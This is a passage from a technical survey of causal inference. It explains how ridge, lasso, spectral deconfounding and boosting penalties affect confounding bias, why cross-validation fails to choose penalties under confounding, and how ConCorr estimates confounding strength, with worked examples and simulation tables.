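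Raising the penalty well above the best value for prediction can reduce the loss under intervention only modestly. With two cases per input and ζ = 0.2, the best penalty is 0.10 for prediction and about 0.25 for intervention. The excess loss under intervention is 2.00 without a penalty, 1.44 with the best penalty for prediction, and 1.32 with the best penalty for intervention, so most of the reduction comes from ordinary protection against overfitting. The extra penalty matters more as ζ grows, because the best penalty for intervention rises with ζ and becomes infinite at ζ = 1, whatever the value of γ.

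These formulas describe the limit of infinitely many inputs, but the paper's simulations with 300 inputs match them closely, even when the inputs are non-Gaussian with finite fourth moments. The analyst still has to know ζ to use the formulas.

### When the confounder has already shrunk the coefficients

Suppose the hidden cause in the sign-reversal example contributes −2Z to the outcome instead of −10Z. The bias of the slope is then −0.6, so the fitted slope is 0.4, while the true slope is 1. Any positive ridge penalty shrinks the fitted slope further below 1. The confounding strength is −1.5 and the best multiplier is 2.5, so ridge regression would need a negative penalty, which favors larger coefficients.

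Vankadara and colleagues call this self-induced regularisation: when ζ is negative, the fitted vector is shorter than the causal one, so the data already come with some shrinkage built in. With limited data, a penalty still has to control the variance, and the two considerations pull in opposite directions. Zero or a negative value is the best penalty if

−ζ × ‖ã‖²/σ̃² ≥ γ max(1, γ)/(1 − γ)²

With ‖ã‖²/σ̃² = 5 and ten cases per input, this holds for ζ below about −0.02. With two cases per input, ζ must be −0.4 or less, and close to γ = 1 the variance is so large that practically no amount of negative confounding is enough. Negative penalties also occur without any confounder. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) cites experiments on real data in which a negative penalty was best for ordinary prediction.

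Whether shrinking helps thus depends on the sign of ζ, which we can't learn from the records. The usual argument for a positive sign relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which a and Γ are nearly perpendicular when there are many inputs. With d inputs, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.1 for 100 inputs. For ζ to fall outside the range from 0 to 1, the cosine must be negative and larger in size than the ratio of the shorter vector's length to the longer one's. With 100 inputs this is unlikely unless one vector is less than about a tenth as long as the other, in which case there is hardly any bias or hardly any effect.

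With a single input, independence only means that the bias is as likely to raise the coefficient as to lower it. Suppose the causal slope is 1 and the bias is either 3 or −3, with equal probability. The fitted slope is then 4 or −2. Multiplying it by 0.1 gives squared errors of 0.36 and 1.44, which average 0.9, slightly better than the error of 1 from setting the slope to zero. Some shrinkage is therefore better on average than discarding the fit, even though discarding it would be better when the fitted slope is −2. Vankadara and colleagues remove the uncertainty about which case holds only by letting the number of inputs grow.

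Shrinkage can also help when independence fails. Facebook's ad targeting was far from independent of the outcome, but it exaggerated a positive effect, which puts ζ between 0 and 1. A farmer who gives more fertiliser to poor soil violates independence in the other direction. The poor soil makes the fertiliser look less beneficial than it is, or even harmful, and no positive penalty can correct either error. An analyst who knows why people chose their inputs may therefore learn more about the sign of ζ from those reasons than from the principle.

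### When the confounders are on record

A penalty can also create confounding bias in data that would otherwise give the right answer. Suppose the analyst of the original sign-reversal example has a record of Z. Regressing Y on X and Z without a penalty gives the correct coefficients, 1 and −10. Now let the analyst penalise the coefficient on Z alone, by minimising

E(Y − wX − vZ)² + λv²

The penalty pulls v towards zero. Because X predicts Z, w can change to make up for part of what v no longer contributes. Each unit of X comes with 0.3 units of Z on average, so if the penalty removes a share s of the −10, the slope on X changes by 0.3 × (−10) × s = −3s.

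| Penalty λ | Coefficient on Z | Slope on X | Observational loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.011 | −9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | −6.7 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | −3.3 | −1 | 5.4 |
| Infinite | 0 | −2 | 11 |

An infinite penalty on the coefficient on Z has the same effect as hiding Z, and the slope on X returns to −2. Even at a moderate penalty of λ = 0.05, the estimated effect of X is wrongly 0, yet the model accounts for 96% of the variance of Y, compared with 98% for the correct model. Penalizing the coefficient on X as well does not help, because the slope on X is still 0 at λ = 0.05 and is negative for any larger penalty.

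Hahn and colleagues named this problem regularisation-induced confounding in 2018. DiTraglia and Liu (2025), in *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference*, give an exact formula for it when the analyst penalises the coefficients β of the controls but not the coefficient of the input of interest, D:

bias = ρ̂ᵀ [I − (R + λI)⁻¹R] β

The vector ρ̂ contains the slopes from regressing each control on D, and the matrix R measures the variation of the controls that is unrelated to D. The bracket is the part of β that the penalty removes. In the example, R is only 0.1 because X and Z nearly move together, so even a penalty of 0.05 removes a third of β. DiTraglia and Liu accept that a little bias may be worth a large reduction in variance, but they object that analysts choose λ according to how large they expect β to be, when the resulting bias depends just as much on ρ̂.

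Adding a model of how the controls influence D does not solve the problem by itself. Let γ_j be the influence of control j on D. If the controls are uncorrelated and have variance 1, omitting them biases the coefficient of D in proportion to the sum of the products β_jγ_j. A convenient prior makes all the β_j and γ_j independent with mean zero, so with many controls the products nearly cancel. If the vectors β and γ each have length about 1, the sum is typically about 0.1 with 100 controls and 0.01 with 10,000. DiTraglia and Liu, following Linero, call this prior a dogmatic belief that there is no selection bias, and point out that someone who held it would have no reason to adjust for the controls.

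The same cancellation makes a and Γ nearly perpendicular under independent mechanisms and keeps the average confounding small in Janzing's bound. One can at least argue that it holds for causes nobody recorded. If an analyst chose controls because they affect both D and the outcome, assuming this cancellation contradicts the reason for including them.

### What recent methods do about it

DiTraglia and Liu avoid the problem by regressing Y and D separately on the controls. They then obtain the causal coefficient β by dividing the covariance of the two sets of residuals by the variance of the D residuals. Independent priors on the coefficients of these two regressions do not make β and γ independent, so they do not imply that the selection bias is zero.

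The frequentist version, double machine learning, uses the same residuals. In the example where Z is recorded, a penalty of 0.05 in both regressions leaves a little of Z in each set of residuals, and the estimated slope is 0.93 instead of 0. The error is small because it involves the product of the two regressions' errors, but a penalty of 1 still gives −1.3. With p controls and n cases, DiTraglia and Liu prove that the bias of the naive Bayesian estimate shrinks like p/n, and that of both double methods like p²/n². For 100 controls and 10,000 cases, these rates are 0.01 and 0.0001. Their Bayesian version also accounts for the uncertainty in the two regressions, and in their simulations it had lower errors and more reliable intervals than the alternatives. These results assume that the controls include every common cause.

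Another remedy is to give the outcome model an estimate of the propensity score as an additional input, so that the model keeps a summary of the confounding even if the penalty suppresses individual controls. Jacobs, van Wieringen and van der Pas (2026), in *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis*, do this in a model made of many small decision trees, with a horseshoe prior that shrinks small contributions strongly and large ones hardly at all, but sets none to exactly zero. They tested it on simulated data with 100 patients and 500 covariates. Five covariates were strong confounders and between 1 and 20 were weak ones. The weak confounders influenced treatment more than the strong ones did, but had only a quarter of their effect on the outcome. As the number of weak confounders grew, the horseshoe model stayed accurate, while the error of a competing method that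 favours using few covariates rose sharply and its intervals contained the true effect less often. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the competitor dropped the weak confounders. This fits the theory, but the simulation compared whole methods and did not isolate this step.

A penalty can leave confounding bias even when the treatment is randomised. In *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules*, Rockwell, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of a treatment's benefit passes through an intermediate variable, such as physical fitness in a trial of a lifestyle programme for people with high blood pressure. The trial randomised the programme but not fitness, so fitness and the outcome can still have common causes, and a penalty can weaken the adjustment for them. Rockwell and colleagues therefore add predictions of the intermediate variable under each treatment to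 the outcome model. Their intervals were reliable in simulations, but the simulations had only six covariates and no version without the added predictions, so they don't show how much the predictions help.

The implicit prior of a pretrained network can have the same effect as a penalty. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, examine networks that train on many synthetic datasets and then analyse a new dataset in a single pass. They sampled 512 datasets of 10,000 cases each from the training distributions of three such networks, TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM, and compared the true average effect in each dataset with the raw difference between treated and untreated cases. The two were usually close, so the networks had trained mostly on data with little confounding, and their estimates can still reflect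 that prior even on large datasets. The exact size of the resulting bias is intractable.

Melnychuk and colleagues correct the networks' estimates without retraining. They weight the outcome model's errors by the inverse of each case's estimated probability of getting the treatment it got, then add the difference in weighted errors between treated and untreated cases to the estimated effect. If the network has adjusted too little for a confounder, its errors will differ systematically between cases that were likely and unlikely to get the treatment, and the weighted errors will reflect this. In their experiments, the corrected estimates approached those of the standard frequentist method and often had better-calibrated uncertainty. The guarantee holds only approximately for TabPFN. Beyond about 5,000 training cases, the error term that should vanish began to grow again, apparently because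 the network estimates treatment probabilities near 0 and 1 poorly.

These remedies protect the adjustment for recorded confounders but do not reduce the bias from hidden ones. *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* (2026) describes a penalty meant to reduce that bias by shrinking coefficients only along the directions in which hidden causes move the inputs. The paper calls the result a regularised quantity, not an identified causal effect, because it depends on λ and on how well the analyst knows those directions.

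## Where the bias lies among the directions of input variation

When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, ridge regression multiplies every fitted coefficient by the same number. Real inputs are usually correlated and vary by different amounts, so ridge shrinks some combinations of coefficients far more than others. Whether ridge removes bias or causal effect depends on which combinations contain the bias.

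Suppose a farmer's wetter fields also get denser seed. Water and seed density then mostly rise and fall together, and their difference varies little. If both have the same variance, their sum and their difference are the two principal directions of the inputs. In general, d inputs have d perpendicular principal directions, and the inputs' components along different directions are uncorrelated. These directions are the eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix Σ_XX, and the variance s along each one is the corresponding eigenvalue. Any coefficient vector splits into one coefficient per direction.

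In a direction of variance s, the observational loss multiplies the squared error of the coefficient by s, so with unlimited data the ridge coefficient becomes

w = ã × s/(s + λ)

Ridge regression hardly changes the coefficient in a direction where s is much larger than λ, and shrinks it almost to zero where s is much smaller.

If two directions have variances 10 and 0.1 and a causal coefficient of 1 each, ridge regression with λ = 0.5 multiplies the first fitted coefficient by 0.95 and the second by 0.17.

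| Bias | Fitted coefficients | After ridge | Squared coefficient error | Error weighted by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (1, 3) | (0.95, 0.50) | 4 → 0.25 | 0.4 → 0.05 |
| (2, 0) | (3, 1) | (2.86, 0.17) | 4 → 4.14 | 40 → 35 |

The last column is the excess loss under intervention. In the second row, ridge shrinks the inflated coefficient by 5% and the correct one by 83%, so the coefficients become slightly less accurate overall even though predictions under intervention improve a little. Correcting the first coefficient would take λ = 20, which would shrink the second to 0.005. In the first row, λ = 0.2 corrects the second coefficient exactly and shrinks the first by only 2%.

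Early stopping also favors high-variance directions. If an analyst starts with all coefficients at zero and takes m gradient steps of size η, the fit includes a share 1 − (1 − ηs)^m of the coefficient in a direction with variance s (with a constant factor absorbed into η). With η = 0.05, the fit after five steps includes 97% of the coefficient in the first direction and 2.5% in the second, so bias in a high-variance direction enters the fit almost at once.

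### Many sources mixed at random

Janzing and Schölkopf (2018), in *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models*, study a case that suits ridge. Many independent hidden sources make up the inputs, and their direct effects on the outcome are random weights with variance σ_c². The covariance between the inputs and the hidden contribution then has an average square of σ_c²s in a direction of variance s. Least squares divides this covariance by s, so the squared bias averages

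σ_c²/s

If two input directions have variances of 10 and 0.1, the squared bias is on average a hundred times larger in the direction with variance 0.1. Multiplying this average by the direction's variance s gives σ_c² in every direction, so each direction adds the same amount of confounding to the predictions.

Ridge has exactly the right form for this pattern. If the causal coefficients average zero and have variance σ_a² in every direction, the best multiplier is the causal share of the squared coefficient:

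σ_a²/(σ_a² + σ_c²/s) = s/(s + λ), with λ = σ_c²/σ_a²

A single penalty is therefore right for all directions at once. This extends the Bayesian argument for ridge to inputs with unequal variances.

Overfitting produces the same pattern, since noise in a sample of n cases causes a coefficient error with variance of about σ²/(ns) along a direction with input variance s. Janzing and Schölkopf simulated unconfounded data with ten inputs and tested whether the fitted coefficients leaned towards the low-variance directions. The test mostly gave small p-values with 20 cases, and behaved roughly as it should without confounding only with 10,000 cases. They also use the pattern to estimate the strength of confounding, which requires a sample large enough to rule out overfitting as the explanation.

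### A few strong common causes

The bias from a single confounder can lie in the direction of highest or lowest input variance. Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) compare two extremes. If the noise in the inputs has the same variance in every direction, the confounder creates the direction of highest variance, and the bias points along it. If the noise variances are very unequal and the confounder adds little to them, the bias lies mostly in the direction of lowest variance.

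Both rows of the table can arise this way. Suppose the two inputs have noise variances of 10 and 0.1, and a confounder Z with variance 1 adds 0.1Z to each input and cZ to the outcome. With c = 2.2, the bias is about (0.02, 2). Now suppose the first input is 3Z plus noise of variance 1, and Z does not affect the second. The input variances are still about 10 and 0.1, but with c = 6.7 the bias is about (2, 0). Where the bias lies depends on whether the confounder causes the large variation.

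It often is under dense confounding, where a few hidden causes each influence many of the observed inputs. Ancestry, for example, affects genetic variants all over the genome. In the shared-factor example, 99 inputs all respond to one hidden cause, and only the first input affects the outcome:

X_j = Z + N_j

Y = X₁ + 3Z + ε

All the sources are independent standard normal variables. The inputs have variance 100 along the direction of their average and variance 1 along every other direction. Least squares can predict 3Z by giving the inputs a total weight of about 3, spread evenly because each input is an equally noisy copy of Z. The table shows what happens as the number of inputs grows.

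| Inputs | Bias of each coefficient | Squared length of the bias | Variance of the confounding in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| 99 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 8.91 |
| 999 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 8.99 |

The bias in each coefficient vanishes as the number of inputs grows, but the fitted function absorbs nearly all of the hidden contribution, which has a variance of 9. With 99 inputs, the predicted effect of raising X₁ alone by one unit is 1.03 instead of 1, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But if all the inputs are set at random with their usual correlations, the small errors add up along the shared direction. The fit then has a loss of 18.91, compared with 12 for always predicting zero and 10 for the causal function.

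With many more cases than inputs, ordinary least squares already gets single coefficients nearly right, so one could argue that no special method is needed if only those matter. Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist (2026), in *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting*, connect this to a critique by Grimmer, Knox and Stewart of methods that first estimate the hidden causes and then adjust for them. However, many datasets have fewer cases than inputs, and the analyst then needs a penalty or some other restriction. Ridge is a poor choice here because halving the coefficient in the shared direction takes λ = 100, which shrinks the coefficients in all the other directions to 1% of their size.

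### Spectral deconfounding

In *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018) reverse this order of preference. They assume that the inputs are a linear mixture of a few hidden causes plus noise, and that the outcome is linear in the inputs and the hidden causes. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Find the principal directions of the recorded inputs and the variance s along each.
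2. Shrink the high-variance directions, in the inputs and the outcome alike. Both sides of the equation Y = Xa + E get the same transformation, so the causal coefficients a stay the same.
3. Fit the lasso to the transformed data.

The transformation amounts to giving each direction a weight in the squared loss. Several earlier methods fit this description, with different weights:

| Method | Weight of a direction with variance s | Variance after the transformation |
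|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lasso | 1 | s |
| Principal component adjustment | 0 for the top few directions, 1 for the rest | 0 or s |
| Trim | 1 up to a cap τ, τ/s above it | s or τ, whichever is smaller |
| LAVA | λ₂/(λ₂ + s) | λ₂s/(λ₂ + s) |

Principal component adjustment is common in genetics, but the analyst has to decide how many directions to remove. Ćevid and colleagues proposed the trim transform, which caps the singular values of the input matrix at their median, so the analyst doesn't have to make that choice.

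*A lava attack on the recovery of sums of dense and sparse signals* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao, 2015) introduces LAVA, which writes the coefficient vector as the sum of a dense part, with a ridge penalty λ₂, and a sparse part, with a lasso penalty. For any given sparse part, the best dense part is a ridge fit to the outcome minus the sparse part's prediction. Substituting that fit into the loss leaves a lasso problem with the weights in the table. Ridge shrinks high-variance directions least, so the dense part takes up the confounding there and leaves less of it for the sparse part.

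In the shared-factor example, trimming reduces the variance of the shared direction from 100 to 1, the same as in every other direction. A lasso penalty of 0.06 then moves each coefficient 0.03 towards zero, which removes the 98 spurious coefficients and leaves exactly 1 for X₁. Without trimming, the same result requires a penalty of 6, and is possible only because X₁ responds to Z as the other inputs do. If X₁ were −Z + N₁ instead, the ordinary lasso would drop X₁ at a penalty of about 1, while the 98 spurious coefficients were still half their original size. After trimming, a penalty of 0.06 would still remove the spurious coefficients and leave 0.94 for X₁.

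Ćevid and colleagues prove a general version for data with at least as many inputs (d) as cases (n). If every hidden cause, and every combination of them, influences enough inputs, the squared length of the bias is of order 1/d. Trimming limits how much any direction can magnify this bias, so the average squared contribution of the bias per case falls from a constant to order 1/n. Under further conditions, the lasso then estimates sparse causal coefficients at the same rate as it would without confounding. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the number of cases grows, an error remains, because the bias depends on how many inputs share the confounding.

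The causal coefficients have to be sparse, or restricted in some other way that distinguishes them from the bias. Suppose Z adds 3Z to the outcome and none of the inputs has any effect. The fitted coefficients are then all 0.03. A world with no confounding and a true effect of 0.03 for each input would produce exactly the same distribution of records if its noise had variance 1.09. Trimming and the lasso would set all the coefficients to zero in both worlds, which would be wrong in the second. Chernozhukov and his co-authors designed LAVA for prediction, and they say that the dense and sparse parts cannot be recovered separately in their framework. Ćevid and colleagues can recover the sparse part only because the dense part shrinks as inputs are added in their confounding model.

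Their simulations confirm that the direction of the bias matters as well as its length. They used 200 cases, 600 inputs, 6 hidden causes and 5 inputs with real effects, and repeated each simulation 4,096 times. The ordinary lasso had large errors, but it improved substantially when they rotated the bias to a random direction without changing its length. Principal component adjustment worked well if it removed the right number of directions and much worse if it removed too few. With no confounding, trim and LAVA were about as accurate as the ordinary lasso.

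They also tried the method on the activity of 14,713 genes in 491 samples of human muscle, which came with 65 proxies for hidden confounders. They predicted the activity of one gene from the others, first with the original data and then after removing the influence of some proxies. In one example with five proxies removed, the lasso selected almost entirely different genes the second time. The selections made with Trim and LAVA changed less, and this also held on average over 500 randomly chosen target genes. The comparison only measures stability, though, and a stable selection can still include genes that have no effect or miss genes that do.

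### Why the transformed loss needs a penalty

The transformation alone does not change an unpenalised least-squares fit. When there are more cases than inputs, an unrestricted linear fit can match the best coefficient in each direction separately. Giving one direction a weight of 0.01 makes errors there count less, but the best coefficient in that direction is still ã. Any positive weights therefore give the ordinary, confounded fit.

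Trimming reduces the extra loss a learner incurs by avoiding the confounding. In the shared-factor example, the causal coefficients' loss is 8.91 higher than the confounded ones' on the ordinary observational loss, but only 0.09 higher on the trimmed one. A small penalty can therefore reverse the ranking under the trimmed loss.

For boosting, Nava and colleagues rely on early stopping instead. Boosting builds a function in many rounds, each of which fits a simple model to the current errors and adds a fraction ν of it to the total. In their spectral version, each round fits the errors after multiplying them by the weight of each direction. If the simple model is a full least-squares fit, the share of a direction that the function has learned after m rounds is

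1 − (1 − νw)^m

where w is the weight of the direction. Ordinary boosting of this kind gives all directions a weight of 1, so it learns them at the same speed and stopping early can't separate them. With trim weights and ν = 0.1, the shared-factor example gives:

| Rounds | Shared direction (weight 0.01) | Other directions (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 65% |
| 50 | 5% | 99% |
| 500 | 39% | 100% |
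| 5,000 | 99% | 100% |

Around 50 rounds, the function has learned nearly everything except the shared direction, but after 5,000 rounds the confounding has returned. Nava and colleagues prove that such a window of rounds exists when the numbers of cases and inputs both grow, the confounding lies in the top few directions, and the weights of those directions go to zero.

The theorem also assumes that hardly any of the causal signal lies in those top directions. This condition is hard to meet, because inputs with real effects usually respond to the hidden causes too. In the example, half of the variance of X₁ comes from Z, so a fit that leaves out the shared direction also loses about half of the variance of the causal signal. Stopping after 50 rounds still lowers the excess loss under intervention from 8.91 to 0.66, but nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the missing causal effect.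 The lasso keeps the whole causal signal by using only X₁, with its full coefficient. The theorem covers only the average fit of linear learners, so for boosted trees it explains the idea but does not guarantee the result.

### Forests and boosted trees

The extensions to nonlinear functions apply the weights to the errors Y − f(X), because transforming the inputs before fitting would produce a different function. *Spectral Deconfounding for High-Dimensional Sparse Additive Models* (Scheidegger, Guo and Bühlmann, 2023) does this for sums of separate curves, one for each of a small number of inputs, and proves that the estimates converge to the causal function.

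*Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* (Ulmer, Scheidegger and Bühlmann, 2025) extends the method to random forests, which average the predictions of many regression trees. A regression tree divides the cases into groups and predicts one value for each group, which in an ordinary tree is the group's average outcome. The transformation mixes the errors of different cases, so a deconfounded tree must estimate the values of all groups together, by linear regression, after each split.

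Ulmer and colleagues show that dense linear confounding changes the transformed error of any function only slightly. The root mean squared error changes by an amount at most of order ‖c‖/√min(n, d), where c now lists the effects of the hidden causes on the outcome. But two functions can have nearly the same transformed error and still differ a lot in the directions with low weights, so the limits on tree size still matter.

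In their simulations, 20 hidden causes affected the outcome and all the inputs, but only four inputs affected the outcome themselves, each through a smooth curve. In one run with 1,000 cases and 500 inputs, the deconfounded forest ranked these four inputs as the most important, while the ordinary forest ranked none of them higher than 134th. The deconfounded forest still estimated an almost flat curve for one of the four, whose true effect was subtle.

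Ulmer and colleagues then varied the number of cases, inputs and hidden causes, with 200 new datasets per setting, and measured how far each forest's estimate was from the true causal function. The deconfounded forest was clearly better with more than 20 inputs, but there was no further gain beyond 50. Without confounding, the two forests performed about equally well.

Another test added an artificial confounder of increasing strength to real single-cell data, with 11,485 cells and the activity of 382 genes as inputs. The ordinary forest's predictions changed much more than the deconfounded forest's. The test favours the deconfounded forest because the added confounder was linear and affected every input, as the method assumes.

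Nava and colleagues used the same kind of simulation for boosted trees, with 1,000 cases, 250 inputs, 20 hidden causes and 50 repetitions. Spectral boosting came closer to the causal function than ordinary boosting, and its advantage grew with the number of inputs. It also ran several orders of magnitude faster than the deconfounded forest. Spectral boosting could run for more rounds than ordinary boosting before fitting much of the confounding, but it also got worse if it ran for too many.

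Their version uses LAVA weights and estimates λ₂ from the data. They show that these weights follow from a mixed model in which the confounding is a linear combination of all the inputs with random normal coefficients. In that model, λ₂ is the variance of the noise divided by n times the variance of the coefficients. Unlike the median rule for trimming, which uses only the inputs, the estimate uses the errors of the current fit, so the amount of shrinkage can adapt to the amount of confounding.

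In a test on real data, the coordinates of 506 census tracts were hidden from a dataset of Boston house prices, which made location a hidden confounder. The predictions were then compared with those of a reference model that had access to the coordinates. The mean squared difference was 5.26 for spectral boosting and 45.40 for ordinary boosting. In the ordinary boosting fit, prices first rise with air pollution and then fall sharply, whereas in the reference and spectral boosting fits they fall steadily. The result shows that spectral boosting can partly replace a record of location. It does not show that spectral boosting or the reference model has the right causal effects, because the reference model is also fitted to observational data.

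### Where dense confounding fails

A hidden cause that affects only one input creates no shared pattern among the inputs. If Z influences only X₁ in the shared-factor example, the bias in X₁'s coefficient is 1.5 regardless of the number of other inputs. The variance of X₁ is then 2, so trimming only halves the weight of that direction, and a penalty large enough to remove the bias would also remove real effects of similar size. The Facebook campaigns may have a similar problem, since the state of an ad auction is probably only weakly related to the recorded features of users.

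Between these extremes, the methods lose accuracy gradually as the hidden causes affect fewer inputs. When Ulmer and colleagues let the hidden causes affect only some of the 500 inputs, the deconfounded forest needed about 200 affected inputs to do as well as it did without confounding. With fewer, it still beat the ordinary forest. Nava and colleagues varied the number of affected inputs from 4 to all 250. Spectral boosting's advantage shrank as the confounding became sparser, but the method remained competitive even when few inputs were affected.

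Directions can also have high variance for reasons unrelated to confounding. Inputs may share strong common causes that have no direct effect on the outcome, and the transformation then shrinks harmless variation that could have helped to estimate the causal effects. When Nava and colleagues added enough unrelated variation to the inputs to dominate the top directions, choosing λ₂ by the median rule worked less well than estimating it from the data. Trimming is also weaker when there are few inputs, because the median cap shrinks at most half of the directions. In their simulations, the deconfounded forest did less well when the number of hidden causes approached or exceeded the number of inputs.

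The confounding also has to be roughly linear. In the linear-versus-quadratic example, a linear correction has nothing to remove, but a flexible learner still fits the curve. Nava and colleagues tested this with 50 inputs and a hidden contribution that they changed step by step from Z to Z² − 1. When the contribution was purely quadratic, spectral boosting and the deconfounded forest were hardly better than ordinary boosting.

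A version with a Gaussian kernel, which finds curved patterns among the inputs instead of straight directions, did better in that case but worse than the linear version when the confounding was linear. It also had the lowest error when the hidden cause moved the inputs along a spiral. The confounding must still follow the dominant patterns of variation in the inputs, which can be curved in this version.

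## Choosing the penalty when cross-validation cannot help

The analyst must choose a penalty for ridge regression and the lasso, and a number of rounds for spectral boosting. Analysts usually choose these values by cross-validation. They divide the cases into several parts, fit the model with each candidate value to all parts but one, and measure the squared error on the part left out. They repeat this until each part has been left out once, then keep the value with the lowest average error.

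### Why held-out data favour the confounded fit

The left-out cases are confounded like the rest, so their average error estimates the observational loss. With unlimited data, the unpenalised coefficients ã minimise that loss, so cross-validation selects a penalty of zero, however strong the confounding. In the sign-reversal example, it returns the slope of −2, although any positive penalty would lower the interventional loss. With limited data, cross-validation selects a positive penalty, but only the one that best controls sampling noise.

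Janzing explains the failure through his correspondence between hidden sources and recorded cases. An analyst can guard against overfitting by leaving out some cases and testing the fit on them. The same test for confounding would require replacing the hidden sources' influences with new ones, which means collecting data from a different distribution. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, two formulas often used in place of cross-validation, don't help either. According to Janzing, they would need the number of hidden sources instead of the number of cases, and the analyst doesn't know that number.

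A simulation in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* shows how much this can matter. Each dataset has 400 cases and 80 inputs, 30 of which respond to one hidden cause. The simulation compares an ordinary ridge penalty with a directional one, which adds extra shrinkage along the direction in which the hidden cause moves the inputs. A factor model estimates this direction almost exactly from the inputs alone (the average cosine with the true direction is 0.998). One version of each method chooses the penalty's strength by cross-validation, and another chooses it by comparing the fitted coefficients with the true ones, which is possible only in a simulation.

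The outcome depends on how much of the causal vector lies along the confounded direction. The table uses a mixture with weight 0.3 on that direction and 0.7 on a perpendicular one.

| Method | Excess loss under intervention |
|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | 35.49 |
| Ridge, cross-validated | 35.43 |
| Directional penalty, cross-validated | 35.39 |
| Ridge, tuned with the true coefficients | 2.25 |
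| Directional penalty, tuned with the true coefficients | 0.09 |

Cross-validation removes less than half a percent of the excess loss. Even when the confounded direction is available almost exactly, cross-validation selects little or no penalty there, because that direction helps to predict held-out outcomes. The last two rows are benchmarks rather than usable methods, since they require the true coefficients. They show that good penalties exist, but an analyst would need another way to find them. The benchmark results also depend on how much of the causal vector lies along the confounded direction. The best ridge penalty leaves an excess loss of 7.19 when none of it does, and 0.81 when the weight on that direction is 0.6.

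### Estimating confounding from the direction of the fit

Janzing's alternative is to estimate how strong the confounding is and set the penalty accordingly. He uses the method that he and Schölkopf published in 2018, which relies on the pattern of bias from many randomly mixed sources. If the causal coefficients have variance σ_a² and the sources' effects on the outcome have variance σ_c², the squared fitted coefficient in a principal direction with variance s averages

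σ_a² + σ_c²/s

Strong confounding therefore makes the fitted vector lean towards the low-variance directions. How far it leans depends only on the ratio θ = σ_c²/σ_a².

Suppose 100 inputs have a variance of 4 along half of their principal directions and 0.25 along the other half. Without confounding, each half holds about 50% of the squared length of the fitted vector. With θ = 1, the average squared coefficients in the high- and low-variance halves are in the ratio 1.25 to 5, so the low-variance half holds about 80%. If the inputs had no effect, the low-variance half would hold about 94%. An analyst who finds 80% can infer that θ is about 1.

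This works only because there are many inputs. Without confounding, the low-variance half would still hold at least 80% of the squared length about 8% of the time if there were ten inputs, but practically never with 100.

When the variances take many different values, Janzing and Schölkopf choose the θ that makes the observed direction most probable. Let v_j be the component of the fitted vector along direction j, after scaling the vector to length 1. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood is

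−½ Σ log(1 + θ/s_j) − (d/2) log Σ v_j²/(1 + θ/s_j)

A larger θ raises the second term, most of all when the vector leans towards low variances, but it lowers the first term. (The theorem in their paper has the wrong sign on the first term, though the density from which they derive it is correct.)

The estimate of θ then gives the confounding strength, which Janzing defines as

‖Γ‖²/(‖Γ‖² + ‖a‖²) ≈ τθ/(1 + τθ)

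where τ is the average of 1/s over the principal directions. In the example, τ is 2.125 and the strength is 0.68. This definition agrees with ζ if the bias Γ and the causal vector a are perpendicular, as they nearly are under random mixing with many inputs. Otherwise the two can differ. In the sign-reversal example, Janzing's strength is 0.9 and ζ is 1.5.

### From strength to penalty

Janzing calls the full algorithm ConCorr, short for confounder correction. It has five steps:

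1. Rescale the inputs to variance 1, if this seems appropriate.
2. Fit the coefficients by least squares without a penalty.
3. Estimate the confounding strength from the direction of the fitted vector.
4. Estimate the squared length of the causal vector as the squared length of the fitted vector times one minus the strength.
5. Choose the ridge or lasso penalty that gives the coefficient vector this length.

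The fourth step also assumes that a and Γ are nearly perpendicular, so that their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the fitted vector. The algorithm estimates only the length of the causal vector and takes its direction from the ridge or lasso fit.

Matching the length leaves the ridge penalty too small, even if the estimated strength is exactly right. Under the model of randomly mixed sources, the best ridge penalty is θ itself, which ConCorr has already estimated on the way to the strength. In the example with 100 inputs, the choices compare as follows:

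| Ridge penalty | How the analyst arrives at it | Average squared error per coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-validation with unlimited data | 2.13 |
| 0.33 | ConCorr | 0.64 |
| 1 | Using θ directly | 0.50 |
| Infinite | Setting all coefficients to zero | 1.00 |

ConCorr still gets most of the possible improvement here. Matching the length also works for the lasso, whose penalty is on a different scale from θ.

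### Results in simulations

Janzing tested ConCorr on simulated data with 1,000 cases and 30 inputs. In each run he drew σ_a and σ_c at random between 0 and 1, drew the coefficients from the corresponding normal distributions, and added noise to the outcome. He scored a coefficient vector a′ by its relative squared error,

‖a′ − a‖²/(‖a′ − a‖² + ‖a‖²)

which is 0 for the true vector and 1/2 for a vector of zeros. For least squares with unlimited data, it equals the confounding strength.

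A run counted as a success if its error was at least 0.05 below both baselines, which were the error of the unpenalised fit and 1/2. It counted as a failure if its error was at least 0.05 above either baseline. The success criterion is demanding, because an analyst who doesn't know *a* can't tell which baseline is better. Janzing also ran a version without confounding, with only 50 cases, in which all the error came from overfitting.

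| Data and method | Ridge: success | Ridge: failure | Lasso: success | Lasso: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded, 1,000 cases: ConCorr | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Confounded, 1,000 cases: cross-validation | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Unconfounded, 50 cases: ConCorr | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Unconfounded, 50 cases: cross-validation | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

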